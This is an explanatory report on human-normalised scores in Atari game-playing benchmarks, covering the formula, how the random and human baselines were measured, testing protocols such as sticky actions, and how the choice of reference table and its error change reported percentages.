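# Human-normalised scores in game-playing benchmarks: the formula, the random and human baselines, and why the mean and median disagree

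## What a human-normalised score measures

A human-normalised score measures how well a computer program plays a video game, on a scale where 0% is the average result of a player that presses buttons at random and 100% is the average result of a human reference player. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, have used it as their usual measure for Atari games since 2015. They use it mainly because it lets them combine results from dozens of games with incompatible scoring systems.

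A game-playing benchmark is a fixed set of games with rules for testing programs, which researchers call agents. At each step, an agent receives the current screen, picks an action and receives any points that action earned. One playthrough, which lasts until the game ends, is called an episode. The agent's raw score in a game is its average points per episode over many episodes.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

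Most work with human-normalised scores uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), free software that lets a program play games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced it in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, which the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published in 2013. They wanted to test general competence, and they argued that this requires games varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to resemble problems people actually face, and made by someone other than the experimenter. Atari 2600 games meet the last condition because their developers weren't trying to make learning algorithms look good.

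ALE runs on top of Stella, an emulator of the console. For each frame, it can supply a picture 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and it accepts one of 18 actions (nine joystick positions, with or without the button). It also reads the game's score, converts it into a reward (typically the points gained since the previous frame) and detects the end of the game. The emulator can produce up to 6,000 frames a second, compared with 60 on the real console.

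Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five games and then tested them on 50 others. Later researchers settled on a set of 49 games, then one of 57. The software is still in use. The Farama Foundation maintains *ale-py 0.12.1* by Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2026), which came out in August. Hugging Face's documentation page *Atari Environment* gives the number of available games as more than 100.

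### Why raw scores do not average

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learned each of 49 Atari games from the pixels and the score alone. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2016), van Hasselt, Guez and Silver modified DQN to stop it overestimating how much its actions would earn, and the modified agent is called Double DQN. The 2016 paper reports raw scores for both agents, and three of the games are enough to show the difficulty.

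| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 29.6 | 30.3 | 31.8 |
| Crazy Climber | 10,780.5 | 35,410.5 | 114,103.3 | 101,874.0 |

DQN averages 38,051 points over the three games, and Double DQN averages 33,976. Crazy Climber accounts for more than 99.9% of both totals, so each average is essentially the Crazy Climber score divided by three. Double DQN did better at Pong and Freeway, but this barely affects its average. Going from random play to a perfect game of Pong would add about 42 points to an agent's score, but raise its average by only 14.

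As Bellemare and colleagues pointed out, games differ in how hard they are to learn as well as in their scoring units. Even if every game were scored from 0 to 100, the fiftieth point in one need not be worth the same as the fiftieth point in another. Normalisation puts the scores in common units but does much less to correct for differences in difficulty.

### The formula

For one agent in one game:

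**human-normalised score = 100% × (agent's raw score − random baseline) ÷ (human baseline − random baseline)**

The random baseline is the average raw score of a player that acts at random. The human baseline is the average raw score of the human reference player or players. In the 2015 paper, the reference player was a professional games tester playing under controlled conditions. The denominator, called the human-random gap, is the human baseline minus the random baseline, so the formula expresses the agent's lead over random play as a share of the human's lead. Many papers leave out the factor of 100 and write human level as 1.0. Some, such as *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), take the absolute value of the denominator, which makes no difference as long as the human outscores the random player.

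In Space Invaders, an ordinary case, random play averaged 148 points, the human tester averaged 1,652.3 and DQN averaged 1,975.5. DQN's lead over random play was 1,975.5 − 148 = 1,827.5 points, and the tester's was 1,652.3 − 148 = 1,504.3 points. Dividing DQN's lead by the tester's gives 1.215, or a human-normalised score of 121.5%.

Subtracting the random baseline makes little difference here, since 1,975.5 ÷ 1,652.3 is 119.6%, but a plain ratio is misleading in other games. In Atlantis, random play earns 12,850 points against the tester's 29,028, so a player that had learned nothing would score 44% of human level. In Double Dunk, a basketball game in which a losing side has a negative score, the tester averaged −15.5 and DQN did worse, at −18.07. The plain ratio is 117%, which wrongly places DQN above the tester. The formula gives 17%, because random play averages −18.6 and DQN barely improved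 on it.

The subtraction and division also make the normalised score independent of a game's point scale and starting score. If every score in Space Invaders were multiplied by ten, or every player started with an extra thousand points, the result would still be 121.5%.

### Reading the scale

A score of 0% means that the agent earned as many points as random play, on average, but its play may not be random, and it may have learned something. In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game, the first points come only after a long run of correct moves, and both DQN and random play averaged exactly zero points. An agent that had mastered half of that run would score 0%, the same as one that had mastered none of it.

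A score of 100% means that the agent matched the average points of one particular reference player, and a different player would have set a different baseline. Bellemare and colleagues published scores from a beginner who had never played an Atari 2600 game, and who averaged 156 points in the submarine game Seaquest. The professional tester of 2015 averaged 20,181.8. One of the 2013 learning agents scored 665, which is about 1,160% with the beginner as the human baseline and about 3% with the professional. The test conditions of the two papers were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is enormous. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* follows common usage in calling anything above 1.0 superhuman, but such a score shows only that the agent outscored the chosen reference player's average.

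An agent can score 100% or more without playing as a person would. Bellemare and colleagues found that their best simple baseline in Tennis in effect refused to play and so lost no points. The 2015 baselines for Tennis are −23.8 for random play and −8.9 for the human tester, so an agent that kept its score at zero by never serving would get a normalised score of 160%. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) warns that agents can learn high-reward behaviour that departs from human-like solutions, so it pairs the human-normalised score with a second measure based on the goals in each game's manual.

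A negative score means the agent earned fewer points than random play. In Gravitar, Double DQN averaged 170.5 points and random play averages 173.0, which gives a score of −0.10%. The 2.5-point shortfall is hardly evidence of a real difference, since the gap between human and random play is 2,499 points. Scores can also fall below −100%. Double DQN scored −122% in Skiing, in a separate test that began each episode partway through a human expert's game.

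A score of 300% means that the agent's lead over random play is three times the human's. In Demon Attack, Double DQN averaged 9,711.9 points against the tester's 3,401.3, for a score of 294%. The scale is linear in points, so this score is no good reason to conclude that the agent is three times as skilled. Every 3,249 points in Demon Attack add 100 percentage points, whether they are hard to get or come almost automatically to a player who has learned to stay alive. In a game that lasts as long as the player survives, one well-learned habit can multiply the score many times.

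Other games have a maximum score. A player can win Pong by at most 21 points, and Double DQN did so, for a human-normalised score of 139%. This is the highest score possible in Pong, but it is less than half of Double DQN's score in Demon Attack. A higher percentage means more points only when the game is the same. Across games, the percentages measure how an agent's scores compare with those of two reference players, and using them to compare ability requires a further assumption.

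The score also doesn't measure how much practice the agent needed. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained on 200 million frames per game. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) equates this to more than 38 days of continuous play at the console's normal speed.

### Where the human mark came from

The general form of the calculation is older than the choice of a human as the upper mark. Bellemare and colleagues proposed picking a low and a high reference score for each game and computing

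z = (s − r_min) ÷ (r_max − r_min),

where s is the raw score and r_min and r_max are the two references. They then compared several ways of choosing the references.

One method used only the random agent, with r_min set to zero and r_max to the absolute value of the random agent's average score. This measures an agent in multiples of random play, and it becomes unreliable when random play earns almost nothing. In Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a road, the random agent's average is close to zero, so learning agents that scored between 10 and 20 points had normalised scores in the thousands. In Asteroids, no learning agent had a normalised score above 1. The result also depends on the score at which a game starts. If an agent scores 600 points and a random player scores 100, the agent's normalised score is 6, but adding a thousand points to both lowers it to about 1.5.

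They also tried normalising with 37 simple baselines, using the lowest and highest baseline scores in each game as the references. The baselines were the random agent, 18 agents that always repeated a single action, and 18 that repeated a single action 95% of the time and otherwise acted at random. A score above 1 means that the agent beat all 37. This method is weak in games where every baseline does badly, and one such game, Zaxxon, was enough to distort the average in their results.

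The remaining option was to use the competing algorithms as each other's references, with the worst at 0 and the best at 1. This keeps every score between 0 and 1, but because the scale depends only on the algorithms being compared, the best one gets 1 however badly it plays. In Venture, an agent called BASS scored 1.0 although no agent came close to human performance. With only two algorithms, the better one gets 1 and the other gets 0, regardless of the gap between them.

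Bellemare and colleagues suggested that scores from a human expert and a human beginner could be added to the baseline set, but they gave reasons for caution. People often play without trying to maximise their score, and they bring knowledge that is hard to build into a general-purpose agent. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, a public account of the DQN work, illustrate the second point with Breakout, which a newcomer learns quickly because they already know how to bounce a ball off a wall.

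Mnih and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2013 paper, used a human baseline despite the doubts about human players. They set r_min to the random average and r_max to the professional tester's average. This fixed the most obvious faults of the random-only scale. A constant added to every score now cancels out, and on Freeway, where random play scores 0 and the tester 29.6, DQN's 30.3 points become a sensible 102%. The tester also provided a reference point outside the algorithms being compared, which scoring them against each other had lacked, and one that readers outside the field could understand immediately. The doubts about human players still apply, because the tester's average is part of the denominator, so any oddity in how the tester played a game changes every agent's score on that game.

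### From one game to many

Researchers usually summarise an agent's percentages across games with the mean or the median. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of games. The median is the middle score once they are in order, or the average of the middle two when the number of games is even. The mean and median can rank the same agents differently.

The formula is still used in its 2015 form. *Short-to-Long* (Che, Ivanovic and Pavone, 2026), an NVIDIA Research paper on helping agents learn to value distant rewards, writes out the formula and applies it to 57 Atari games. The paper's agent improved on its comparison agent in 40 of them, and the median improvement across the games was 0.049, or about 5% of the gap between the random and human scores.

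Zhou and colleagues use the human-normalised score for a single game, so they have no scores to combine across games. They had agents play Breakout on a second computer, watching its monitor through a camera and sending keystrokes through an emulated keyboard. An agent trained in ordinary simulation averaged 11.3 in that simulation, or about 1,130%. The same agent averaged 0.015 when it played through the camera and keyboard, while one trained on the physical equipment reached 0.49.

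## Obtaining the random and human reference scores

Both reference scores in the formula come from experiments, and how researchers run them affects every percentage they calculate. Later papers often copy the scores from an earlier table instead of remeasuring them. At least two tables of human scores are in use, and they differ on 33 of the 49 games they share.

### The random player

Mnih and colleagues used a random player that chose an action ten times a second. The emulator ran at 60 frames a second, so the player held each action for six frames. Ten times a second is about as fast as a person can press the fire button, and this rate avoided spurious baseline scores in a handful of games. DQN chose an action every fourth frame, or 15 times a second, so it could change actions more often than the random player, whose score defined 0%.

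They also tried a random player that chose a new action on every frame, 60 times a second. In 43 of the 49 games, this changed DQN's normalised score by 5% or less. The six exceptions were Krull, Robotank, Demon Attack, Boxing, Crazy Climber and Breakout. DQN scored far above the human tester in all six, and its lowest normalised score among them was 277%, in Krull.

Some algebra explains why the affected games were ones where DQN did so well. Writing human level as 1 and subtracting 1 from both sides of the formula gives

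score − 1 = (agent − human) ÷ (human − random).

The random baseline now appears only in the human-random gap. Changing it scales the agent's distance from human level, so the effect grows from zero for an agent at exactly 100% to a large change for one at 1,700%. In Boxing, random play averages 0.1 points, the human tester averaged 4.3 and DQN averaged 71.83. If random play had averaged 1.1 instead, DQN's normalised score would have risen from 1,708% to 2,210%. In Fishing Derby, DQN was close to the tester and the gap is 97.2 points, so the same one-point change would have moved its normalised score by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

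### The human tester

One professional games tester supplied the human baseline for all 49 games. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. The baseline for each game is the average score over those episodes. This took roughly 98 hours of practice and up to about 82 hours of scored play, which is probably one reason later researchers have preferred to copy the results.

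The tester used the same emulator as the agents, at the console's normal speed, and could not pause, save or reload a game. The sound was off because the agents received none. Mnih and colleagues argued that this gave the tester and the agents equivalent sensory input. The match was only approximate, since DQN's network received four greyscale images at a time, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels.

A score of 100% therefore represents one skilled player's average after two hours of practice, playing without sound and with a five-minute limit. We can't tell from one player's scores how much another professional's average would have differed. The gap between the beginner's and the professional's Seaquest scores at least shows that the choice of player can matter a great deal.

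### No-op starts

The Atari 2600 had no built-in source of randomness, and ALE originally started every episode of a game in the same state, so the same sequence of actions always produced the same result. An agent could in principle earn a high score by memorising a good sequence, without learning to respond to the screen.

To vary the episodes, Mnih and colleagues used no-op starts, in which each test episode begins with a random number (up to 30) of actions that do nothing. They tested each trained agent on 30 episodes of up to five minutes, and the agent took a random action 5% of the time.

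Idle steps add fairly little variation, since they give at most 31 different starting points, including the one with no idle steps. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, a review of how researchers had been using the software, that idle steps have no effect in Freeway. In every other game, the emulator is still fully predictable once the idle steps are over.

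### Human starts

Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) proposed a harder test in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For each game, they sampled 100 starting positions from a human professional's play. The agent took over from each position and played until the game ended or the episode reached 30 minutes, including the time the human had already played. The score included only the points the agent earned.

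An agent that takes over partway through a game faces a different task, so it needs different reference scores. Nair and colleagues ran the random player from the same starting points as the agents, still at ten actions a second, and they published a separate set of human averages. In three of the games, the change of test affected DQN's normalised score in quite different ways:

| Game | Test | Random play | Human | DQN | DQN, normalised |
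|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | No-op starts, 5 minutes | 222.4 | 1,496.4 | 3,358.6 | 246% |
| Assault | Human starts, 30 minutes | 166.9 | 628.9 | 3,332.3 | 685% |
| Asterix | No-op starts, 5 minutes | 210.0 | 8,503.3 | 6,011.7 | 70% |
| Asterix | Human starts, 30 minutes | 164.5 | 7,536.0 | 124.5 | −0.5% |
| Seaquest | No-op starts, 5 minutes | 68.4 | 20,181.8 | 5,286.0 | 26% |
| Seaquest | Human starts, 30 minutes | 215.5 | 40,425.8 | 2,793.9 | 6% |

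In Assault, DQN's raw score hardly changed, but its normalised score nearly tripled because the human average fell by more than half. In Asterix, the reference scores changed little, but DQN played much worse, which is the kind of failure that human starts are meant to expose. In Seaquest, DQN scored about half as many points and the human average doubled. With the no-op references, DQN's 2,793.9 points would have given a normalised score of 14% instead of 6%.

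A drop in the percentage between the two tests therefore does not by itself show that an agent generalises badly. Readers need the raw scores and both reference scores to tell what changed. In Video Pinball, the human average under human starts is lower than the random average.

The choice of test can also affect a comparison between agents. Gorila, a distributed version of DQN, beat the original in 41 of the 49 games from human starts, but in only 31 from no-op starts.

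Machado and colleagues objected to human starts for several reasons. It is difficult to choose starting points that are meaningful and free of the researcher's bias, and scores from different points are not comparable. For example, a player can win a full game of Pong by 21 points, but not from a point late in the game. The emulator also remains predictable after the agent takes over, so the agent can still succeed by memorising sequences of actions.

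### Five minutes or thirty

Changing from no-op to human starts also raised the time limit from 18,000 frames (five minutes) to 108,000 (30 minutes). A time limit matters most in games where a good player can survive and keep scoring. In Beam Rider, the tester averaged 5,774.7 points under the shorter limit, while the human average under human starts was 14,961.0. In Enduro, a driving game, the averages were 309.6 and 740.2. The starting points changed too, so the increases can't be attributed entirely to the longer limit, but it is the obvious explanation for increases this large.

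Random play will often end well before five minutes, so extending the time limit would tend to raise the human baseline more than the random one. The gap between them would widen, and an agent with the same raw score would get a lower percentage.

Using different time limits for the agent and the human is the more serious problem. If an agent may play for 30 minutes and the human baseline comes from five-minute episodes, the agent has up to six times as long to collect points. This makes no difference in a game where neither player can last five minutes. But if both can survive indefinitely and score at a steady rate, an agent exactly as good as the human would get about 600%, ignoring the random baseline.

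### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed adding randomness throughout the episode instead of only at its start. With their method, called sticky actions, there is a fixed chance on every frame that the emulator ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. They set this chance at 25%. If an agent switches to a new action and keeps choosing it, the chance that the old action continues for exactly k more frames is

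0.25^k × 0.75.

The new action takes effect immediately 75% of the time, after one frame about 19% of the time, and after two frames about 5% of the time. The average delay is a third of a frame, or about six thousandths of a second.

To show that this was enough to defeat memorisation, they tested the Brute, an algorithm designed to exploit a predictable emulator. The Brute records every sequence of actions it tries, follows the best one so far, and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier study, it outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 Atari games. The table compares it with DQN after 50 million frames of training and includes the 2015 random baselines.

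| Game | Random play (2015) | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 210.0 | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 363.9 | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Sticky actions reduced the Brute to roughly the level of random play in all five games but barely affected DQN. Measured against the 2015 references, the Brute's original scores on the predictable emulator come to 81% of human level in Asterix and 85% in Space Invaders, although it was mostly replaying a recording. With sticky actions, its scores fall to 1% and 0%. These percentages are rough because the references and the Brute's scores come from different test procedures.

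The 2015 tester and random player played without sticky actions, so using their scores to normalise a sticky-action result combines scores from different conditions. The error is probably small in most games, because a delay of six thousandths of a second is short for a person, and a random player that holds each action for six frames loses little when some actions start late. The small changes in DQN's scores in the table also suggest this. But Machado and colleagues found that DQN and a second learning method scored lower with sticky actions in Breakout, Gopher and Pong, where timing matters, and a human player might lose points there too.

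They preferred sticky actions to two other ways of adding randomness. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones can be disastrous in a game like Q*bert, where the agent loses a life if it jumps off the pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can send a new command before the mistaken one takes it over the edge. The other method holds each action for a random number of frames, and the agent can't react until those frames have passed.

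### Two tables of human scores

The Double DQN paper by van Hasselt and colleagues reprints the human tester's average scores from 2015 for 49 games under no-op starts. This report has used these human scores for that test so far and will call them the 2015 table.

Later that year, the appendix to *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) listed random and human scores for 57 games under no-op starts. This table includes eight games missing from the earlier 2015 table: Berzerk, Defender, Phoenix, Pitfall!, Skiing, Solaris, Surround and Yars' Revenge. It is therefore a practical choice for normalising no-op results across all 57 games.

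For the 49 games in both tables, the random baselines are identical to the last printed digit. The human baselines match in only 16 games, counting Kung-Fu Master, where they differ by 0.1. The Wang table has a higher human score in 23 games and a lower one in 10. Some differences are tiny, such as 1,652.3 against 1,668.7 in Space Invaders, but others are large enough to change how a reader would interpret a result. The last two columns below normalise the same raw DQN scores from 2015 using each table's baselines.

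| Game | Human, 2015 table | Human, Wang table | DQN with 2015 table | DQN with Wang table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 4.3 | 12.1 | 1,708% | 598% |
| Fishing Derby | 5.5 | −38.7 | 93.5% | 171.5% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 15,693.4 | 6,951.6 | 13% | 30% |
| Seaquest | 20,181.8 | 42,054.7 | 26% | 12% |
| Assault | 1,496.4 | 742.0 | 246% | 604% |
| Beam Rider | 5,774.7 | 16,926.5 | 120% | 39% |
| Enduro | 309.6 | 860.5 | 97% | 35% |
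| Name This Game | 4,076.2 | 8,049.0 | 278% | 86% |

In Boxing, a seemingly small difference between the human averages has a large effect on DQN's normalised score. DQN's lead over random play is 71.83 − 0.1 = 71.73 points with either table. The human-random gap, which is the denominator, is 4.3 − 0.1 = 4.2 points in the 2015 table and 12.1 − 0.1 = 12.0 in the Wang table. The human averages differ by less than eight points in a game where DQN scored more than 70, but that difference nearly triples the denominator.

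In Fishing Derby, the score is the player's catch minus the opponent's, so it can be negative. DQN averaged −0.80 and random play averages −91.7, which gives DQN a lead of 90.9 points. The gap between the human and random scores is 97.2 points in the 2015 table but only 53.0 in the Wang table. The same DQN score is therefore just below human level using the 2015 table and well above it using the Wang table.

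Beam Rider and Name This Game cross the 100% line in the other direction. Over all 49 games, DQN scores above 100% in 23 with the 2015 table and in 22 with the Wang table. Mnih and colleagues counted a score above 75% as comparable to the tester, and DQN passed that mark in 29 games. With the Wang table it passes in 26, which is still more than half, so their overall conclusion still holds even though several individual results no longer do.

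The two tables are especially misleading when someone compares percentages across papers, because the normalised score can fall when the raw score rises, and vice versa. Wang and colleagues also reported results for DQN, with different raw scores from those of 2015. Their DQN averaged 88.0 points in Boxing, up from 71.83, but its normalised score fell from 1,708% to 732.5%. In Fishing Derby, the raw score fell from −0.80 to −4.9, while the normalised score rose from 93.5% to 163.8%.

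### Where the newer scores came from

Wang and colleagues give no source for the human scores in their table and don't describe the player, the practice time or the number of episodes. The random baselines must be copies of the 2015 ones, because a new run of random play would almost never produce the same averages to one decimal place in 49 games. The 16 matching human scores also suggest that not all of the table's measurements were new.

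A longer time limit could explain part of the difference. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) took its random and human scores from the Wang table. It allowed agents 30 minutes per episode instead of five, and stated that Wang's team had done the same. If the human player also had 30 minutes, human scores should rise in games where good players survive and stay the same in games that end early. This fits the large increases in Seaquest, Beam Rider and Enduro.

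Nair and colleagues published human averages for human starts, which provide a rough check because they also come from a test with a 30-minute limit. They are 40,425.8 in Seaquest, 14,961.0 in Beam Rider and 740.2 in Enduro, all much closer to the Wang table than to the 2015 one.

But extra time could not have lowered the same player's Ms. Pac-Man average from 15,693.4 to 6,951.6, because points in that game only accumulate. The human-starts average is 15,375.0, close to the 2015 figure. The averages for Fishing Derby and Demon Attack also fell, and their human-starts averages of 5.1 and 3,442.8 nearly match the 2015 table. Assault's average fell too, but its human-starts average of 628.9 is closer to the Wang table.

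A different player, a new set of attempts or a copying error could each explain some of these decreases. The published figures aren't enough to tell which, or whether one table is right and the other wrong. The 2015 table has a documented protocol, which makes it the better choice for a five-minute test on the original 49 games, but it understates what a good player can do in 30 minutes in games like Seaquest. The Wang table covers more games and may suit longer episodes better, but the paper doesn't describe its human measurements in enough detail for anyone to repeat them.

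The Wang table may not provide a fully matched comparison even in a 30-minute test. The agent in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* averaged 340,076 points in Atlantis, or 2,023% of human level. That percentage uses a human score of 29,028.1, the same as the tester's average from five-minute episodes. The comparison is fair if the tester always lost before the five minutes were up, but it favours the agent if the limit cut some episodes short. Neither table includes the episode lengths needed to tell which happened.

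### What a paper has to report

The simplest remedy is to print the random and human scores used for each game and name the paper they were copied from. Citing the 2015 paper for the formula doesn't show which table was used, since the same formula works with either.

Papers can easily omit the source of their human scores. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn a simulation of a game and practise inside it. They trained new players entirely within the finished simulations and tested them in the real games. They divided the loss of performance in each game by the human-random gap to compare losses across the 26 games of Atari 100k, a test in which an agent may learn from only 100,000 steps of play per game. Their main text gives the formula but doesn't specify which human scores they used.

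In Pong, one of their agents, STORM, averaged 18.7 points, and the new player trained in its simulation averaged −21.0, a loss of 39.7 points. The gap between the human and random scores is 30.0 points in the 2015 table and 35.3 in the Wang table, so the loss is 132 percentage points with the 2015 table and 112 with the Wang table. The result is very poor either way, but anyone trying to reproduce the number would need to know which gap to use.

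Copying reference scores also introduces small discrepancies. For random play in Q*bert from human starts, Nair and colleagues give 271.8 points, while the Double DQN paper gives 183.0 and doesn't explain the change. Rounding also matters when the random and human scores are close. In Double Dunk, they differ by 3.1 points, so rounding DQN's average from −18.07 to −18.1 lowers its normalised score from 17.1% to 16.1%.

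Authors who measure new references need to report much more:

- For the random player, the set of available actions and the number of choices per second. A uniform choice among Pong's three useful actions is not the same policy as a uniform choice among all 18 that the emulator accepts.
- For the human baseline, the number of players, their experience, their practice time, the number of scored episodes and the spread of the scores. The reprinted 2015 table has only an average for each game.
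- For both references and the agent, the starting method, the time limit, the probability of a sticky action and the event that ends an episode. Losing one life and losing the whole game are different endings, and researchers have used both in training.

Machado and colleagues set a useful example by reporting the experimental conditions for their agents. They listed the action set (all 18 actions), the maximum episode length (18,000 frames), the number of frames per action (five), the sticky-action probability, and whether the agent could see how many lives it had left. They also gave the number of training frames, episodes in each average, and separate training runs. A similar list for the human and random players would let another researcher repeat the measurements, or at least recognise when a new agent has played under different rules.

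## Computing the score for one game, and what an extreme human score does to it

The human-normalised score is the agent's raw score minus the random score, divided by the human score minus the random score. The larger the denominator, the less each raw point adds to the normalised score. In the Wang table, which lists no-op reference scores for 57 games, the denominator ranges from 2.2 points in Double Dunk to almost 70,000 in Private Eye.

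### What one point is worth

Each extra point adds 100 ÷ (human-random gap) percentage points to the normalised score. The references below come from the Wang table.

| Game | Random play | Human | Human-random gap | Value of one point, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Dunk | −18.6 | −16.4 | 2.2 | 45.5 |
| Robotank | 2.2 | 11.9 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 12.0 | 8.3 |
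| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 35.3 | 2.8 |
| Video Pinball | 16,256.9 | 17,667.9 | 1,411.0 | 0.07 |
| Gopher | 257.6 | 2,412.5 | 2,154.9 | 0.05 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0 | 4,753.3 | 4,753.3 | 0.02 |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 69,546.4 | 0.0014 |

The division is meant to correct for differences in point scales, so a low value per point isn't a fault in itself. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt and colleagues note that eating one ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points, while no reward in Pong is larger than 1.

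Normalised scores can distort an average across games when the gap between the human and random scores is very small or very large compared with the differences between agents. Wang and colleagues tested five agents on every game. In Double Dunk, the five averages ran from −12.5 to 18.5, a spread of 31 points. That is 14 times the gap, so the best and worst agents are about 1,400 percentage points apart after normalisation. In Private Eye, the averages ran from 103 to 206, a spread of only about 0.15% of the gap, or 0.15 percentage points. In an average over both games, the differences between agents in Double Dunk therefore count thousands of times as much as those in Private Eye.

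Double Dunk also shows how misleading a large percentage can be. Van Hasselt and colleagues list it among the most noteworthy improvements of Double DQN over DQN, from 17% to 397%, or from −18.07 to −6.3 points. The agent at 397% still lost by about six points on average, while the human tester lost by 15.5, and an agent that drew every game would have scored 600%.

The gap is smaller still with human starts, where random play averages −16.0 and the human averages −14.4. Each point then changes the normalised score by 62.5 percentage points. DQN averaged −21.6 in that test, 5.6 points worse than random play, which gave it a normalised score of −350%.

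### How an error spreads through a small gap

All three scores in the formula are averages over a limited number of episodes, so all three contain some error. Write the human-random gap as G and the normalised score as s, with human level as 1. For a small error e, the effect on s is approximately:

- e ÷ G if the error is in the agent's raw score
- −s × e ÷ G if it is in the human baseline
- (s − 1) × e ÷ G if it is in the random baseline

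A small gap between the human and random scores magnifies all these errors. For an agent far above human level, errors in those two reference scores matter much more than an error in the agent's own score, because s multiplies them.

In Double Dunk, the best agent from Wang and colleagues, which replayed experiences it had predicted badly more often than others, averaged 18.5 points. Its normalised score is (18.5 + 18.6) ÷ 2.2, or 1,686%. An error of 0.1 points in the agent's average would change this score by about 5 percentage points, while the same error in the human average would change it by about 77.

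Larger errors need the full formula. This table keeps the agent's 18.5 points and the random baseline fixed and changes only the human average.

| Human average | Human-random gap | Agent's normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| −14.4 | 4.2 | 883% |
| −15.4 | 3.2 | 1,159% |
| −16.4 (published) | 2.2 | 1,686% |
| −17.4 | 1.2 | 3,092% |
| −18.4 | 0.2 | 18,550% |

Lowering the human average by one point adds 1,406 percentage points to the agent's score, while raising it by one point subtracts only 527. An error that shrinks the gap between the human and random baselines changes the score more than an equal error that widens it, so a noisy human baseline tends to inflate the scores of good agents, even when the noise is equally likely to go either way.

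A little noise in the human average could change the agent's normalised score substantially. Suppose the human's results in Double Dunk had a standard deviation of three points between episodes, and the baseline was an average over 20 episodes. The standard error of that average would be 3 ÷ √20, or about 0.67 points, which is nearly a third of the gap between the human and random averages. Moving the human average up or down by one standard error would change the agent's score to about 1,290% or 2,420%, respectively. The three-point figure is invented because the published tables don't include the spread, but it doesn't seem extreme for a basketball game.

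Even rounding noticeably changes the score. Wang and colleagues print 1,723.3% for this agent, 37 percentage points more than their printed references give, probably because they calculated it before rounding. A gap of 2.15 points would explain the difference, and it could appear as 2.2 when the references are rounded to one decimal place. The choice between the two published human tables matters more. With the tester's −15.5 from the 2015 table, the agent's score is 1,197%.

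In Private Eye, errors in the human average have almost no effect on DQN's normalised score. DQN averaged 1,787.57 points there in 2015, which is 2.53% of human level. If the human average were wrong by a thousand points, that figure would change by less than 0.04 percentage points, because the gap between the random and human scores is large and DQN's score is low. In Asteroids, where DQN's score is also low, the human average is 13,156.7 in one table and 47,388.7 in the other, but DQN's normalised score only falls from 7.3% to 2.0%.

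### When the human scores below random play

Random play is hard to beat in Video Pinball, presumably because the ball earns points by bouncing around even without skilled play. With no-op starts, the human in the Wang table averaged 9% more than random play. With human starts, random play averaged 20,452.0 points and the human 15,641.1, so the human-random gap is −4,810.9. Video Pinball is the only one of the 57 games with a negative gap in either test.

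Double DQN averaged 148,883.6 points from human starts, more than nine times the human's average. The formula gives

(148,883.6 − 20,452.0) ÷ (15,641.1 − 20,452.0) = 128,431.6 ÷ (−4,810.9) = −26.70,

or −2,670%. Van Hasselt and colleagues print +2,669.60%. Their formula has no absolute value in it, but this result requires one: they must have divided by the size of the gap and ignored its sign. Their other entries for the game fit the same explanation.

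| Player | Average points | Formula as written | With absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 15,641.1 | 100% | −100% |
| DQN | 20,228.1 | 4.65% | −4.65% |
| Random play | 20,452.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Double DQN | 148,883.6 | −2,670% | 2,670% |
| Double DQN, tuned | 367,823.7 | −7,221% | 7,221% |

Without the absolute value, the best agent in the table would come last. With it, more points always mean a higher percentage, and a positive score means that the agent beat random play.

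Making the denominator positive doesn't restore the meaning of 100%. The human now scores −100%, and 100% corresponds to 25,262.9 points, which is as far above random play as the human was below it. DQN outscored the human by 4,587 points, or 29%, yet its normalised score of −4.65% looks far short of human level.

The size of the percentage is no more meaningful, because a stronger human baseline should lower the agent's score and here it raises it. If the human had played better and averaged 20,000 points, the gap between human and random play would have shrunk to 452 points, and Double DQN's score would have risen from 2,670% to about 28,400%. The agent's score grows without limit as the human average approaches the random average from below, and it starts to fall only after the human average passes the random one.

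Later papers wrote the absolute value into the formula explicitly. They include *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, by van Hasselt and colleagues, and two 2026 papers, *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* and *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*. Both 2026 papers take their reference scores from *Agent57*, by Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020).

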